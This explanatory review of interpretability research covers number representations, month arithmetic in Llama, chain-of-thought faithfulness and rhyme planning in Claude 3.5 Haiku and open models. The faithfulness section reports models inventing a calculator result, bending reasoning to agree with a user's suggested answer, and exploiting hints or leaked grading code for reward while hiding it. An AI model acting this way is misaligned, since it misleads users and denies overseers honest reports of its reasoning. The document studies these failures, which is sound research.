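The periods of 2, 5 and 10 found in language models' representations of numbers also appear in the text used to train them. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) counted how often each number from 0 to 999 occurs in a training corpus. A Fourier transform of the counts alone showed peaks at periods of 2, 5 and 10, presumably because people write even and round numbers more often. Every pretrained model they examined had the same peaks in its number embeddings, from GloVe, an older method that learns a list of numbers for each word, to DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters.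 A researcher who reports only these peaks is therefore reporting a pattern already present in the number counts.

A peak at period 10 does not guarantee that a model can use a number's last digit. Fu and colleagues illustrate this by splitting each number into its last digit *r* and its number of tens *m*, so that 37 has *r* = 7 and *m* = 3. If a model represents the number as *Ar* + *Bm*, the size of *A* determines the height of the peak. Numbers with the same last digit form tight, easily separated groups when *B* is small, but the groups overlap when *B* is large, even though the peak is just as high.

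They tested this with probes that predict a number's last digit from its embedding. With embeddings from a 300-million-parameter transformer, the probe got 87% right, a figure converted from their score, which corrects for guessing. An LSTM, an older kind of language model, had a larger peak after training on the same text, but with its embeddings the probe did no better than the 10% expected from guessing.

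Fu and colleagues then retrained the transformer on altered versions of the text. When they moved the numbers from one document to another, accuracy fell to 36%. When they drew every number at random according to its overall frequency, accuracy fell to chance. Accuracy was 51% with at most one number in each stretch of text and 79% with up to eight. The peaks remained after all of these changes. So a usable last digit comes partly from the words around a number and partly from the other numbers nearby. This is stronger evidence about the data than the correlation Merullo and colleagues reported between word counts and linear formulas, because Fu and colleagues changed the data and retrained the model.

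The results depend on the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights, as well as on the data. With a different optimiser, accuracy on the original text was 75% instead of 87%. When Fu and colleagues trained models on addition alone, the results also depended on how the numbers were divided into tokens. The models developed clear periods when trained on sums of long numbers, which take several tokens. When the sums fitted into single tokens, the models' representations varied with the optimiser and the random starting point.

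Fu and colleagues count Nanda and colleagues' study of the small transformer among those that inferred too much from Fourier peaks. That seems unfair, since Nanda and colleagues also replaced and deleted parts of the computation. But the warning does apply to anyone whose only evidence is peaks in a language model.

A mathematical explanation exists for some related shapes. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, start from a regularity in ordinary text: how often two months occur together depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. They compare each pair's frequency with what chance would give, using approximately

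*M*(*i*, *j*) = log(*P*(*i*, *j*) / *P*(*i*)*P*(*j*)),

where *P*(*i*, *j*) is the probability that words *i* and *j* occur near each other, and *P*(*i*) and *P*(*j*) are their separate probabilities. In a table of *M* for the twelve months, each row is the row above it shifted by one place. The natural building blocks of such a table are waves, for the same reason as in the modular addition table. Simple word-embedding methods learn the strongest building blocks first, and the strongest pair of waves places the months on a circle.

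The predicted shapes closely match those in word embeddings and language model activations. The circle of months remained even when Karkada and colleagues removed all the statistics about months occurring together, because words such as "ski" and "beach" also carry information about the season. They mention number lines as another case for the theory, but they did not test arithmetic. The theory would need something more to explain periods of 2, 5 and 10, since a tendency for nearby numbers to occur together favours long periods.

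### Six months after August

Feucht and colleagues found that Llama 3.1-8B works out the month six months after August by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, using the same machinery as for ordinary sums, and only later converting 14 into February. The model could have rotated halfway round the circle of months, much as the small transformer does with numbers mod 113. Because the circle makes rotation the obvious mechanism, this case is a good test of how far such explanations go.

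Feucht and colleagues searched for the directions in the activations that carry the sum, separately for each type of question, by training them to produce the right change in the output. As the tests on sparse autoencoders showed, that kind of search can find directions that change the output as intended but that the model doesn't itself use. The transfer between tasks is more convincing. When they copied the sum from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February", and it gave the predicted month about as often as it answers such questions correctly without intervention. When they copied the sum from a month question into an addition problem, the model answered 14, or sometimes 114, and never a month. This transfer worked in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were 100 too high as successes. The copied sum also distinguished 9 from 21, although both mean September.

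Probes detected the circle at the word "August", but at the position where the model produces its answer, they did not detect it reliably until layers 22 to 25, after the addition in layer 18. The waves at layer 18 had periods such as 2, 5 and 10, not 12. Feucht and colleagues had trained the probes for these waves only on plain sums, but changing the activations along the same directions also changed the model's answers about months, weekdays and hours. They had to make the waves ten times as strong as normal, which suggests that other parts of the model also influence the answer.

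The text statistics explained the circle but suggested the wrong computation, and the outputs gave a better clue. For questions about up to twelve months ahead, the model was right 82% of the time, and most of its errors came when the answer passed the end of the year, as in "two months after December". On a circle, the step from December to January is the same as any other, so these errors fit poorly with the idea that the model rotates, but they do not show what it does instead. The model also made errors on longer intervals, and there the researchers could see where it went wrong. They took months questions that it had answered incorrectly, such as "twenty months after October", and copied its internal sum into a plain addition prompt. In 63% of these interventions, the model gave the correct total, which is 30 in this example. In those cases, it had added correctly and then failed to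 turn the total into a month.

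## Written reasoning that works backwards from a suggested answer

Claude 3.5 Haiku explained how it had added 36 and 59 after it had given the answer, so the explanation could not have affected the sum. But language models often write out their steps before they answer, in text that researchers call a chain of thought. This can improve the answer, because later steps can build on earlier ones. A chain of thought is faithful if it reports the steps that actually produced the answer.

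Lindsey and colleagues compared three short chains of thought from Claude 3.5 Haiku. In all three, the model writes the digit 8 at a crucial step, but the attribution graphs suggest it gets to the 8 in a different way each time.

### Three routes to the same digit

The easiest problem was floor(5 × √0.64), where "floor" means rounding down to a whole number. The user said they had worked it out by hand and got 4. The model wrote that the square root of 0.64 is 0.8 and that 5 times 0.8 is 4. The written square-root step matches what the model did, because in the graph, features for 64 and for taking a square root led to a feature for "the square root of 64 is 8", which led to the digit 8.

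The next problem was floor(5 cos(23423)), with no suggested answer. The model wrote that, "using a calculator", the cosine was about −0.8939, and it concluded that the answer was −5. It had no calculator, and the graph for the digit 8 in that cosine contained no sign of a calculation. Lindsey and colleagues think the model was guessing. They call this "bullshitting", in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of making something up without regard for whether it is true. The right answer is 3, because 23,423 radians is 3,727 full turns plus about 5.568 radians, and the cosine of that angle is about 0.755.

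In the last case, the user asked the same question about cos(23423) but claimed to have worked it out by hand and got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was about 0.8, that 5 times this was about 4, and that the user's calculation was correct. The graph showed that features for the user's 4 and for the coming multiplication by 5 together activated a feature for "4 divided by 5 is 0.8", which led the model to write the 8 in 0.8. The 5 came partly from the question and partly from the model's own earlier statement that it would multiply the cosine by 5. So the model chose the cosine to suit a later step, much as it sometimes chooses words to suit a rhyme. Lindsey and colleagues call this motivated reasoning.

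The researchers tested this route in the original model just after it had written "0." and was about to write the next digit. Normally it gave 8 a probability of 67% and 9 a probability of 13%. The researchers suppressed five groups of features in turn ("4", "5", "divide by 5", "4 / 5 = 0.8" and "say 8"), setting the features to minus five times their normal activation. Each time, 8 stopped being the most likely digit. In three runs 4 replaced it, with a probability of 80 to 97%, perhaps because the model still drew on the user's 4 but no longer divided it. In another run 3 became the most likely digit, at 61%, and in the remaining run 9 did, at 45%, while the probability of 8 fell to 9%. The results are good evidence that the features affect the digit, but interventions this strong are a poor guide to how much each feature contributes in normal use.

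The evidence that the model guesses the cosine is weaker than the evidence that it divides backwards, because it rests on not finding a computation. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that their method may have missed one. For instance, the model could favour digits that are common in cosines. About 41% of random angles have a cosine with an absolute value of at least 0.8, so a guess that starts with 0.8 or 0.9 is sensible.

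The graphs also don't explain why the model used the hint, since that depends on attention. Lindsey and colleagues chose these prompts with a clear idea of what they would find. They say the examples are somewhat artificial and don't simulate an audit in which nobody knows what to look for.

### The part of the test that anyone could run

Lindsey and colleagues also changed the user's suggested answer. When the user claimed to have got 1, 2 or 3, the model wrote that cos(23423) was about 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6, and its final answer matched the user's each time. In the square-root problem, the model wrote 0.8 and finished with 4 whichever of the three answers the user suggested. When the suggestion was 3, it wrote that its original calculation had been incorrect and then gave 4 again.

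This experiment uses only the model's outputs, which are enough to show that the written reasoning is unfaithful. The cosine of 23,423 does not depend on what the user believes, so an answer that changes with the user's belief did not come from calculating the cosine.

The original hint of 4 would have shown very little by itself, because the true cosine of 0.755 rounds to 0.8. A model that actually calculated the cosine, rounded it to one decimal place and multiplied by 5 would also have written 0.8 and then 4. The user could have got 4 by leaving a calculator set to degrees. In degrees, 23,423 is 65 full turns plus 23, and the cosine of 23° is about 0.92. Five times that is 4.6, which rounds down to 4.

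The hint of 3 is more revealing because 3 is the right answer. Actually calculating the cosine would still have given about 0.755, but the model wrote 0.6. Anyone who checked only the final answer would have marked the response correct.

### Varying the hint and the multiplier

The results from the four hints don't fully establish whether the model divides the hint by the multiplier. With a multiplier of 5, division gives the same result as doubling the hint and putting a decimal point in front, so 1 becomes 0.2 and 2 becomes 0.4 either way. A better experiment would also vary the multiplier. If the model works backwards by division, it should write a cosine of about *h*/*m*, where *h* is the hint and *m* is the multiplier. The table gives the cosine that each explanation predicts.

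| Hint *h* | Multiplier *m* | Divides *h* by *m* | Doubles *h* after the point | Copies *h* after the point | Calculates the cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 0.80 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.755 |
| 3 | 5 | 0.60 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.755 |
| 4 | 8 | 0.50 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.755 |
| 2 | 8 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.755 |

A researcher would collect many responses for each pair and fit a line,

stated cosine = *α* + *β* · (*h*/*m*).

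A model that always divides should give a *β* near 1 and an *α* near 0. One that calculates the cosine, or makes a guess unrelated to the hint, should give a *β* near 0. Values in between would suggest that the model uses different methods on different occasions, or that the hint only shifts its guess in one direction.

Because the result is rounded down, any cosine from *h*/*m* up to just below (*h* + 1)/*m* leads to the suggested answer. With *h* = 4 and *m* = 8, a model could write 0.6 and still finish with 4. The researcher should therefore also compare how often the stated cosine falls in this range with and without a hint.

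The most important control is to collect hint-free responses for every multiplier, since the multiplier alone might affect the guess. Another control would mention the number without suggesting it as the answer, for example by calling the problem "exercise 4". If the cosine still came out as *h*/*m*, the model would be reacting to a nearby number and not to the user's claim. The same hints and multipliers should not affect problems the model can solve, such as the square root of 0.64. The researcher should also use many angles, chosen in advance and including some with negative cosines, because with only one angle some hints will happen to fit the truth, as 4 nearly did.

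Two further variations would test the order of the steps. The researcher could ask for the cosine before revealing the multiplier. The model would then have the hint but nothing to divide it by, so its cosine should no longer depend on *m*. The researcher could also replace the model's 0.8 with 0.3 and let it continue. If it then wrote 1.5 and 1, the final answer would depend on the written steps. If it still answered 4, the hint would also be affecting the final answer directly.

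With access to the output probabilities, the researcher could even study a single response by keeping everything the model had written up to "0.", changing only the user's 4 to a 3, and seeing how the probability of each next digit changed. This test relies partly on hindsight, since the graph had already suggested a division by 5, but it uses nothing from inside the model.

### How often models mention the hints they use

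The cosine problem is one carefully chosen case. Output-only studies began earlier and have covered far more questions. Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, biased the prompt, for example by arranging the worked examples so that the right option was always (A). The bias changed the models' answers, but their written explanations did not mention it.

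In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) adapted this design for models trained to reason at length. They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint and selected the cases where the model switched to the hinted option. They used six kinds of hint, including a user's opinion, a black square beside the correct options in the worked examples, and what looks like leaked grading code. According to the summary in *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026), the reasoning models mentioned the hints they had used only 25 to 39% of the time. Anthropic, whose researchers ran the study, points out that there is no specific reason a chain of thought must reflect the model's true reasoning.

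In another of their tests, models earned a reward for choosing the wrong answer that a hint pointed to. They learned to exploit the hints but rarely admitted it, and often made up reasons why the wrong answer was right, according to VentureBeat's *Don't believe reasoning models' chains of thought, says Anthropic*.

A model that doesn't mention a hint in its reasoning is not necessarily concealing it. *Unfaithful chain-of-thought as nudged reasoning*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that models write things down when later steps depend on them, such as the result of a long conversion or a fact recalled from memory. A hint is already in the prompt, where the model can use it at every step, so there is little need to write it out. On this view, the hint can push each sentence slightly towards one answer without appearing in the text. This explanation fits multiple-choice questions better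 than the cosine problem, where the hint determined one specific number.

Whether a model mentions a hint also depends on whether the hint is right. Cornish and Rogers (2025) gave DeepSeek R1, an open reasoning model, 445 logic puzzles. It acknowledged strong harmful hints in 94.6% of cases but helpful hints in fewer than 2%. When a hint is helpful, the model may also find a valid argument for the answer, and readers then can't tell from the text how much the hint contributed.

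Anthropic has since stated, in the documents it publishes with new models, that these models rarely use such hints, in some settings "essentially not at all". *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a 2026 LessWrong post, disputes this. An automated research system developed at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, repeated the experiment of Chen and colleagues on thirty models, ten of them Claude models. All thirty still followed hints, though the newer Claude models did so less often than the older ones and followed incorrect hints less often than correct ones. When the hints were incorrect, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly ignored those given as the user's opinion, but it followed those marked by a black square on 24% of eligible questions and those in leaked grading code even more often.

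All thirty models were more faithful when they followed an incorrect hint than when they followed a correct one, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. Part of this gap arises because the test counts a correct hint only if the model got the question wrong without it, and models sometimes get such questions right on a second attempt anyway. To correct for this, the post's author asked each of these questions five times without a hint and dropped the ones the model ever answered correctly, about 41%. The gap shrank to 19 points but remained for every model.

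OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models followed incorrect hints at some of the highest rates but rarely mentioned the hints. However, OpenAI, like Google and now Anthropic, provides only a summary of its newest models' reasoning, so a hint missing from the summary may have been in the full text. The results also depend on which model grades the reasoning. With Claude Opus 4.8 as the grader, the post found DeepSeek R1 far more faithful than Chen and colleagues had reported, but when the much older Claude 3 Opus graded the same responses, the result was close to their figure. The author is about 85% confident in the basic conclusions, but exact percentages from studies of this kind deserve less confidence.

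Planted hints may also exaggerate the problem, since ordinary users don't paste grading code into their questions. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for unfaithful reasoning without such hints. One method is to ask two questions that can't have the same answer, such as whether one river is longer than another and whether the second is longer than the first. If a model answers yes to both and gives a different argument each time, at least one argument probably did not produce its answer. A single contradiction could be a slip, so the pattern has to recur. The study found that models trained to reason at length were generally more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful. Chua and Evans (2025) had also found such models substantially more faithful, but *Lie to Me* (2026) notes that they tested only hints that gave the user's opinion.

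### Whether the answer comes before the reasoning

If a model's answer is fixed before it starts writing, its chain of thought can only justify that answer. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) tested for this without examining the model's internals, by cutting the reasoning short or inserting mistakes and checking whether the answer changed. Models relied on the reasoning much more in some tasks than in others.

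In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) combined such tests with internal evidence. They gave yes-or-no questions from four tasks to five small open models (1.5 to 9 billion parameters). Replacing the reasoning with three dots changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of the 20 model-task combinations.

They then trained probes to predict the model's final answer from its activations at the last token before the reasoning began. They scored the probes by AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For Gemma 2 9B, the largest of the models, the probes' success depended on the task.

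| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | AUC of the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 87.4% | 87.8% | 0.999 |
| Judging social behaviour | 89.8% | 88.6% | 0.996 |
| Judging sports statements | 77.8% | 89.0% | 0.956 |
| Logical deduction | 65.4% | 89.6% | 0.878 |

The probe was most accurate where reasoning did not help the model. On the anachronism questions, it predicted the model's answers almost perfectly even though 12% of them were wrong, so it must have detected more than the correct answer.

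But an answer that a probe can read early can still change. On the sports task, Gemma 2 9B changed its answer 52% of the time when three dots replaced its reasoning, even though the probe had an AUC of 0.956. On the anachronism task, where removing the reasoning made little difference, a misleading chain of thought changed more than half of the answers in every model.

To test whether the early answer has any effect, Cox and colleagues added the probe's direction to the activations. This flipped answers more often than adding a random direction of the same length. The written reasoning then often changed to suit the new answer. In one case the model said that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In others it stated only true premises and drew a conclusion that did not follow from them. Because the researchers added the direction at every token while the model was writing, the results show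 that the direction can influence the answer during the reasoning, but not that the model's state beforehand had already determined it. In a reasoning model, adding the direction rarely flipped the answer either way.

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied reasoning models that decide whether to call an external tool. A probe could predict the decision with high confidence, in some cases before the model had written any reasoning. Steering flipped between 7 and 79% of decisions, depending on the model and the benchmark, and the reasoning often justified the flip. Because that range is so wide, the results don't show that these models generally decide first and reason afterwards.

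*Why2Speak* (2026) found the opposite pattern in a model that has to choose between acting and abstaining. Probes at a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through the reasoning had an AUC of 0.64 to 0.68, about the same as the 0.631 achieved by a classifier that read only the text. At the end of the reasoning, the AUC rose to 0.976, but the paper warns that by then the probe may only be detecting a conclusion the model has just written down. The earlier results suggest that this model did not settle its decision in advance, or at least not in a form a simple probe can find. Any claim about an early decision should include a text-only classifier as a control.

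These studies can show that an answer was present early, but not how it led to a particular written step. Similarly, with enough hints and multipliers, the hint experiments could show that the model's cosine depends on *h*/*m*, but not how the model computes it. A model that divides 4 by 5 would write 0.8, and so would a model that tries several cosines and keeps the one that gives 4 when multiplied by 5. Lindsey and colleagues found the division itself in a single response. Suppressing any part of the route from the user's 4 to the 8 changed the next digit. Anthropic estimates that it takes a few hours to understand the mechanisms in a prompt of tens of words, and a current reasoning model may write thousands of words before it answers.

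## The rhyme-planning experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku

Given the opening line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude 3.5 Haiku completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The second line has to rhyme with the first and make sense after it. Lindsey and colleagues considered two ways a model could do both. It could improvise, writing most of the line without regard to the rhyme and looking for a word that fits only at the end. Or it could plan, picking a likely last word before it starts the line and choosing the earlier words to lead to it.

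Either method can produce this couplet. Once the line reads "His hunger was like a starving", "rabbit" is an obvious ending even if the model hadn't represented the word before then. A model that improvised should reach the last word without a suitable rhyme more often than one that planned, but one good couplet can't show how often that happens.

A corpus of poems doesn't show whether the model plans its rhymes either. Word counts might show that "rabbit" often occurs near "carrot", and a rhyming dictionary would show that few words rhyme with "grab it". Those facts make "rabbit" an unsurprising ending, but a finished poem looks the same whether the poet found the rhyme first or last, and a model trained on poems need not work the way poets do.

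One could argue from the training objective either that a model plans ahead or that it improvises. Models learn to predict one token at a time, which suggests improvisation, but looking ahead can help them predict the next token. A LessWrong thread about Anthropic's summary quotes a remark, apparently from one of the researchers, about the answer "An astronomer". To choose "An" over "A", the model has to anticipate a word that starts with a vowel.

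According to Anthropic, the researchers set out to show that the model didn't plan its rhymes, and expected to find two parallel paths, one making sure that the last word made sense and the other that it rhymed. They found evidence of planning instead, which makes it less likely that they read their own expectations into the graph.

### "Rabbit" and "habit" at the line break

Lindsey and colleagues traced the word "rabbit" back through an attribution graph and found that an important part of the path ran through the line break, which the model processes as a separate token. Features at the word "it" activated features for rhyming with that sound. The rhyme features then activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The "rabbit" features contributed to "say rabbit" features at "starving", where the model predicts the line's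 last word.

Attention can carry information from the line break to a much later word, but the graph doesn't show why the model attends to the line break at that point.

The features for the planned words seem to be ordinary word features. The "green" feature used in later tests, for example, is active on the word "green" in many contexts, even when it is misspelled. Someone labelling the feature from passages would correctly call it "green", but that label wouldn't show that the feature can also be used to plan the end of a line.

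### Changing the candidates

Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph by intervening on the original model at the line break. They finalized their feature labels and groups before measuring the results. To suppress a group of features, they usually set it to minus ten times its normal activation. In one set of tests, they kept the text up to "starving" and recorded only how the line ended. In another, they let the model write the whole second line and estimated the probability of each final word from 500 samples. The table gives the most likely endings they reported.

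| Change at the line break | Ending after "like a starving" | Final word when the model writes the whole line |
|---|---|---|
| None | rabbit 81%, habit 19% | habit 34%, it 34%, rabbit 22% |
| Suppress "rabbit" | habit 95%, rabbit 2% | it 44%, habit 26%, rabbit 2% |
| Suppress "rabbit" and "habit" | "crab, it" 7%, rat 6% | it 30%, several others at 1% |
| Suppress both and add "green" | green 17%, "gremlin green" 14% | green 73%, sheen 3% |
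| Suppress rhymes with "it" | jaguar 35%, cobra 21% | blabber 5%, grabber 4% |
| Suppress rhymes with "it" and add rhymes with "ee" | chimpanzee 42%, flea 10% | glee 14%, see 5% |

The middle column is good evidence that the candidates at the line break affect the last word. "Like a starving habit" makes little sense, yet the model gave it a probability of 95% once the researchers suppressed "rabbit". Without the rhyme features, the model still named animals, as "like a starving" requires, but they no longer rhymed. When the researchers added a different sound, the model named an animal that matched that sound.

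The model produced the couplet with "rabbit" by taking the most likely token at every step. When it sampled its words instead, only 22% of its lines ended in "rabbit", and a third ended in "it", as in "he was gonna stab it". The two candidates in the graph therefore account for just over half of the endings.

Suppressing "rabbit" made the model switch to "habit" when the beginning of the line was fixed. Short accounts of the study often leave out that condition. When the model wrote the whole line, "habit" fell from 34% to 26% of endings. "It" gained ten points, and various rarer words such as "regret" replaced the rest of the lost endings. With 500 samples, these percentages are accurate to about four points either way, so the fall in "habit" is probably real.

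Interventions this strong also have side effects. In the whole-line test with both words suppressed, all six example lines begin with "de" (two with "delighted", and the others with "delicious", "delightful", "debating" and "debated"), while none of the six baseline examples do. The intervention changed more than the planned ending, whatever the cause.

Lindsey and colleagues also tested whether the location of the intervention mattered. At each token in turn, they suppressed the features for "rabbit" and "habit" and added the one for "green". This affected the last word only when they did it at the line break. Suppressing "rabbit" and "habit" elsewhere would do little, because their features are active only at the line break. Adding "green" later in the line also had no effect, which is more informative. If the added activation simply made the word more likely wherever it was applied, it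 should have worked closer to the end of the line too.

### Writing towards the rhyme

An early representation that causes a particular later word is evidence of forward planning. It doesn't show that the model also chose the words in between to suit that ending, which is called backward planning. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, require both before they describe a model as planning. (Ameisen also worked on the Haiku study.)

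Lindsey and colleagues computed a second graph, for the word "like" in "His hunger was like". In it, the "rabbit" features at the line break promoted features for a comparison ending in a noun, which made "like" more probable. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features after the model had written "His hunger was", the model continued with "a powerful habit" instead of "like a starving rabbit".

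This result is the best evidence against pure improvisation. If the model were purely improvising, the rhyme would have no influence until the last word, so removing a candidate rhyme should leave "like a starving" in place. Instead, the sentence changed three words before the end.

The lines with "green" also changed from the beginning. In one example, the model wrote about freeing the carrot "from the garden's green", adapting the line to an ending that didn't rhyme with "grab it".

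To check that this wasn't limited to one couplet, Lindsey and colleagues added the features for "rabbit" and "green" to a random sample of 25 poems. The model ended its line with the added word in 70% of cases. After a first line about the moon's gentle light, it originally wrote "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" added, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit" added, it wrote about "the path of a lone white rabbit".

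One of the published successes ends in "a timid hare", although the added word was "rabbit". Either the researchers counted near-synonyms or the example doesn't belong in the list. The example does suggest that the feature represents the idea of a rabbit as well as the word.

### Does steering reveal a plan?

Adding a word shows how the model responds to an ending that someone else chose, so the 70% figure doesn't measure how often the model plans on its own. There is no reason to think it was going to end the poem about the moon with "green", which spoiled the rhyme. A model that normally improvised might still have connections that let a strong signal at the line break affect the rest of the line. Adding "green" would then create a plan where there was none.

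Suppression is better evidence of what the model does on its own, because it acts on features that were active without any intervention. In the carrot couplet, suppressing the "rabbit" features reduced "rabbit" endings from 22% to 2%.

But setting a feature to minus ten times its normal activation pushes the model away from the word, so, as in the cosine problem, the effect is a poor measure of how much the feature normally contributes. Setting the feature to zero would be a better test. The attribution graph estimates the normal contribution, but only in the replacement model.

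Planning still explains this couplet much better than improvisation does. The candidate words were present before the line began, they influenced both "like" and "rabbit", and adding "green" worked only where the graph showed them. An improvising model could perhaps produce one of these results, but it is hard to see why it would produce all three.

The experiments don't establish how fixed the ending was at the line break. The model had at least two candidates at once, and the sampled lines often ended in neither, so "deciding on the rhyme" may be too strong a description. The model may have something closer to a short list that makes some sentences more likely than others, and the choice among them may depend on the words it happens to write first.

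### How often it happens

Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in about half of the poems they investigated. They suggest that in the rest, the transcoder may have lacked features for the planned words, or the model may not have planned. If the first explanation is right, Claude 3.5 Haiku might plan nearly all its rhymes. But it might also plan fewer than half, since finding a feature for a later word doesn't show that the model uses it, and the detailed causal tests cover only one couplet.

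The couplet was also selected from the method's successes, and the method gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of prompts. This selection does little to weaken the claim that the model can plan a rhyme, but it greatly weakens any claim about what the model usually does.

According to the Manifund page of a project to study planning in other models, Anthropic provided "only a single piece of evidence" for a single prompt. This criticism overlooks the 25 poems and the various interventions on the carrot couplet. But it is fair about unprompted planning, because the detailed evidence for that does come from one prompt. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026), the paper that came out of the project, more moderately calls the Haiku work a "qualitative study" and proposes simpler tests.

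Outsiders can't check the result directly, because Anthropic has not released the model's weights. They can give Claude the same first line and count how often each word ends the second, but they can't suppress "rabbit" at the line break. They can look for the same mechanism only in models whose weights are public.

### The same couplet in Claude Opus 4.6

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) returned to the carrot couplet in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, using a larger model, Claude Opus 4.6, and a different tool. Several of these Anthropic researchers had also worked on the original study. The tool consists of two language models that both start as copies of the model under study. One writes a description of an activation, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from that description. Training rewards the pair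 for accurate reconstructions.

At the line break, the description of Opus 4.6's activation repeatedly mentioned a rabbit. It also quoted a sentence about wearing a white jacket, which appears nowhere in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their tool produces made-up details, so they look for recurring themes. However, a language model that recovered only the carrot and the rhyme from the activation could still have inferred the rabbit.

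The researchers therefore tested the description causally. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese", and converted both the old and the new description back into activations. They then added the difference between the two at the line break:

*h* → *h* + *α*‖*h*‖ · *Δ*/‖*Δ*‖

Here *h* is the original activation, *Δ* is the difference between the two reconstructions, and *α* sets the size of the change relative to *h*. When *α* was 0.5 or higher, "rabbit" no longer appeared as an ending, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, in roughly equal numbers.

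Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that steering succeeded only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd, such as one about the hunger "of a mouse in a house of a cat". When they replaced the activation outright with the edited reconstruction, Opus 4.6 didn't change its ending. The same replacement consistently produced "mouse" in Claude 3.5 Haiku, at the layer where the original study had located the plan. They suggest that in Opus 4.6 the plan may matter most at another layer or be spread over several tokens, or that their reconstruction may be too inaccurate.

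There is some evidence that a larger model, Opus 4.6, also represents the rhyme early, but it is weaker than the evidence for Haiku. It comes from the same couplet, which Anthropic published in March 2025, so Opus 4.6, unlike Haiku, may have been trained on it. Its unedited completion also matched Haiku's word for word. If Opus 4.6 had memorized the line, "rabbit" could be present at the line break because the model was recalling a known ending rather than working out a rhyme. Repeating the test on unpublished first lines would remove this doubt.

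## Tests for planned rhymes in open models, from the text and from inside

Researchers have also tested models that anyone can download for planned rhymes, using hundreds of new first lines instead of one well-known couplet. Some of the tests need only the text a model writes, so outsiders could run them on commercial models too.

### Taking away the first line

Given the first line "The house was built with sturdy, reddish brick", Gemma 2 9B wrote "And stood for years, enduring every trick". Maar and colleagues use this second line to explain their regeneration test. They delete the first line and the word "trick", then have the model continue "And stood for years, enduring every". The prompt no longer contains "brick", so if the model still tends to supply "trick" or another word with the same ending, the remaining words must favour that rhyme.

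One line isn't enough to settle this. Many people would probably end this one with "storm", and a model might well do the same. Maar and colleagues therefore had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write first lines for ten rhyme families, such as words that rhyme with "light", and kept twenty lines from each family for testing. Each model wrote a second line 50 times for each test line, which gave 1,000 couplets per family. A regenerated word counted as a success if it belonged to the right family, even if it wasn't the original word.

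Some successes will be due to chance, because words like "light" and "night" end many lines of verse whatever came before. Maar and colleagues estimate the chance rate as how often, on average, the regenerated word belongs to any given one of the other nine families. This corrects for popular rhymes, because each family is the right one for its own lines and a wrong one for all the others. A family that turns up equally often everywhere therefore raises the success rate and the chance rate by the same amount.

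All 23 models, which come from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families and have 1 to 32 billion parameters, beat chance on the planning tests. Larger models generally did better, and models trained to follow instructions did better than their base versions. These results are hard to explain if models only ever choose a rhyme when they reach the end of the line.

### Topic and line length

The words of a line can make its rhyme more likely without any planning if the line shares a topic with the one before it. For example, a first line that ends in "night" is often about the night. The second line will probably stay on that subject, and a line about stars or lamps may well end in "light".

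Maar and colleagues partly answer this. They also changed the rhyme by altering the model's activations, without changing the text of the first line. When they then removed the first line, the models supplied the new rhyme almost as often as they had supplied the original rhyme in ordinary couplets. The topic of the first line can't explain this, since that line ended in a different rhyme. However, the researchers calculated the alteration from other lines with the new rhyme, so it may have carried over some of the subjects those lines share, such as the sadness that is probably more common in lines ending in "pain" and "rain".

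A cleaner control would use pairs of first lines that differ only in their last word, such as "sturdy, reddish brick" and "sturdy, reddish stone", so that both second lines would be about the same kind of house. If the lines written after "brick" still led to words like "trick" more often than the lines written after "stone", the topic would be a poor explanation for the difference.

The model could also be writing without regard to the rhyme until a rhyming word happens to fit, then using that word to end the line. After "The lanterns cast a golden", it would stop at "light" if the line had to rhyme with "night", but continue with "glow across the street" if it had to rhyme with "feet". The regeneration test would then show that "The lanterns cast a golden" favours "light", even though the model had chosen no earlier word for the rhyme.

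One could test for this by cutting the second line in half and having the model complete the first half many times without the first line in the prompt. If the model only determines where the line ends, the first half should carry no trace of the rhyme beyond what the topic explains. Neither control requires access to the model's internals.

### Choosing between "a" and "an"

The article test checks for preparation over a much shorter distance. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", a model should write "an", because "accountant" comes next. The model could do this without having chosen a single noun, since "auditor" also takes "an".

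Hanna and Ameisen tested this on 458 descriptions of jobs and objects, using Qwen-3 models of different sizes. About 77% of the descriptions call for "a", so a model that always wrote "a" would look fairly good. They therefore report recall separately for each article, meaning the share of descriptions calling for that article on which the model writes it. Recall for "a" was above 0.8 in every model. Recall for "an" was zero in the models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, which always wrote "a". It rose through the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models and exceeded 0.8 only at 14 billion.

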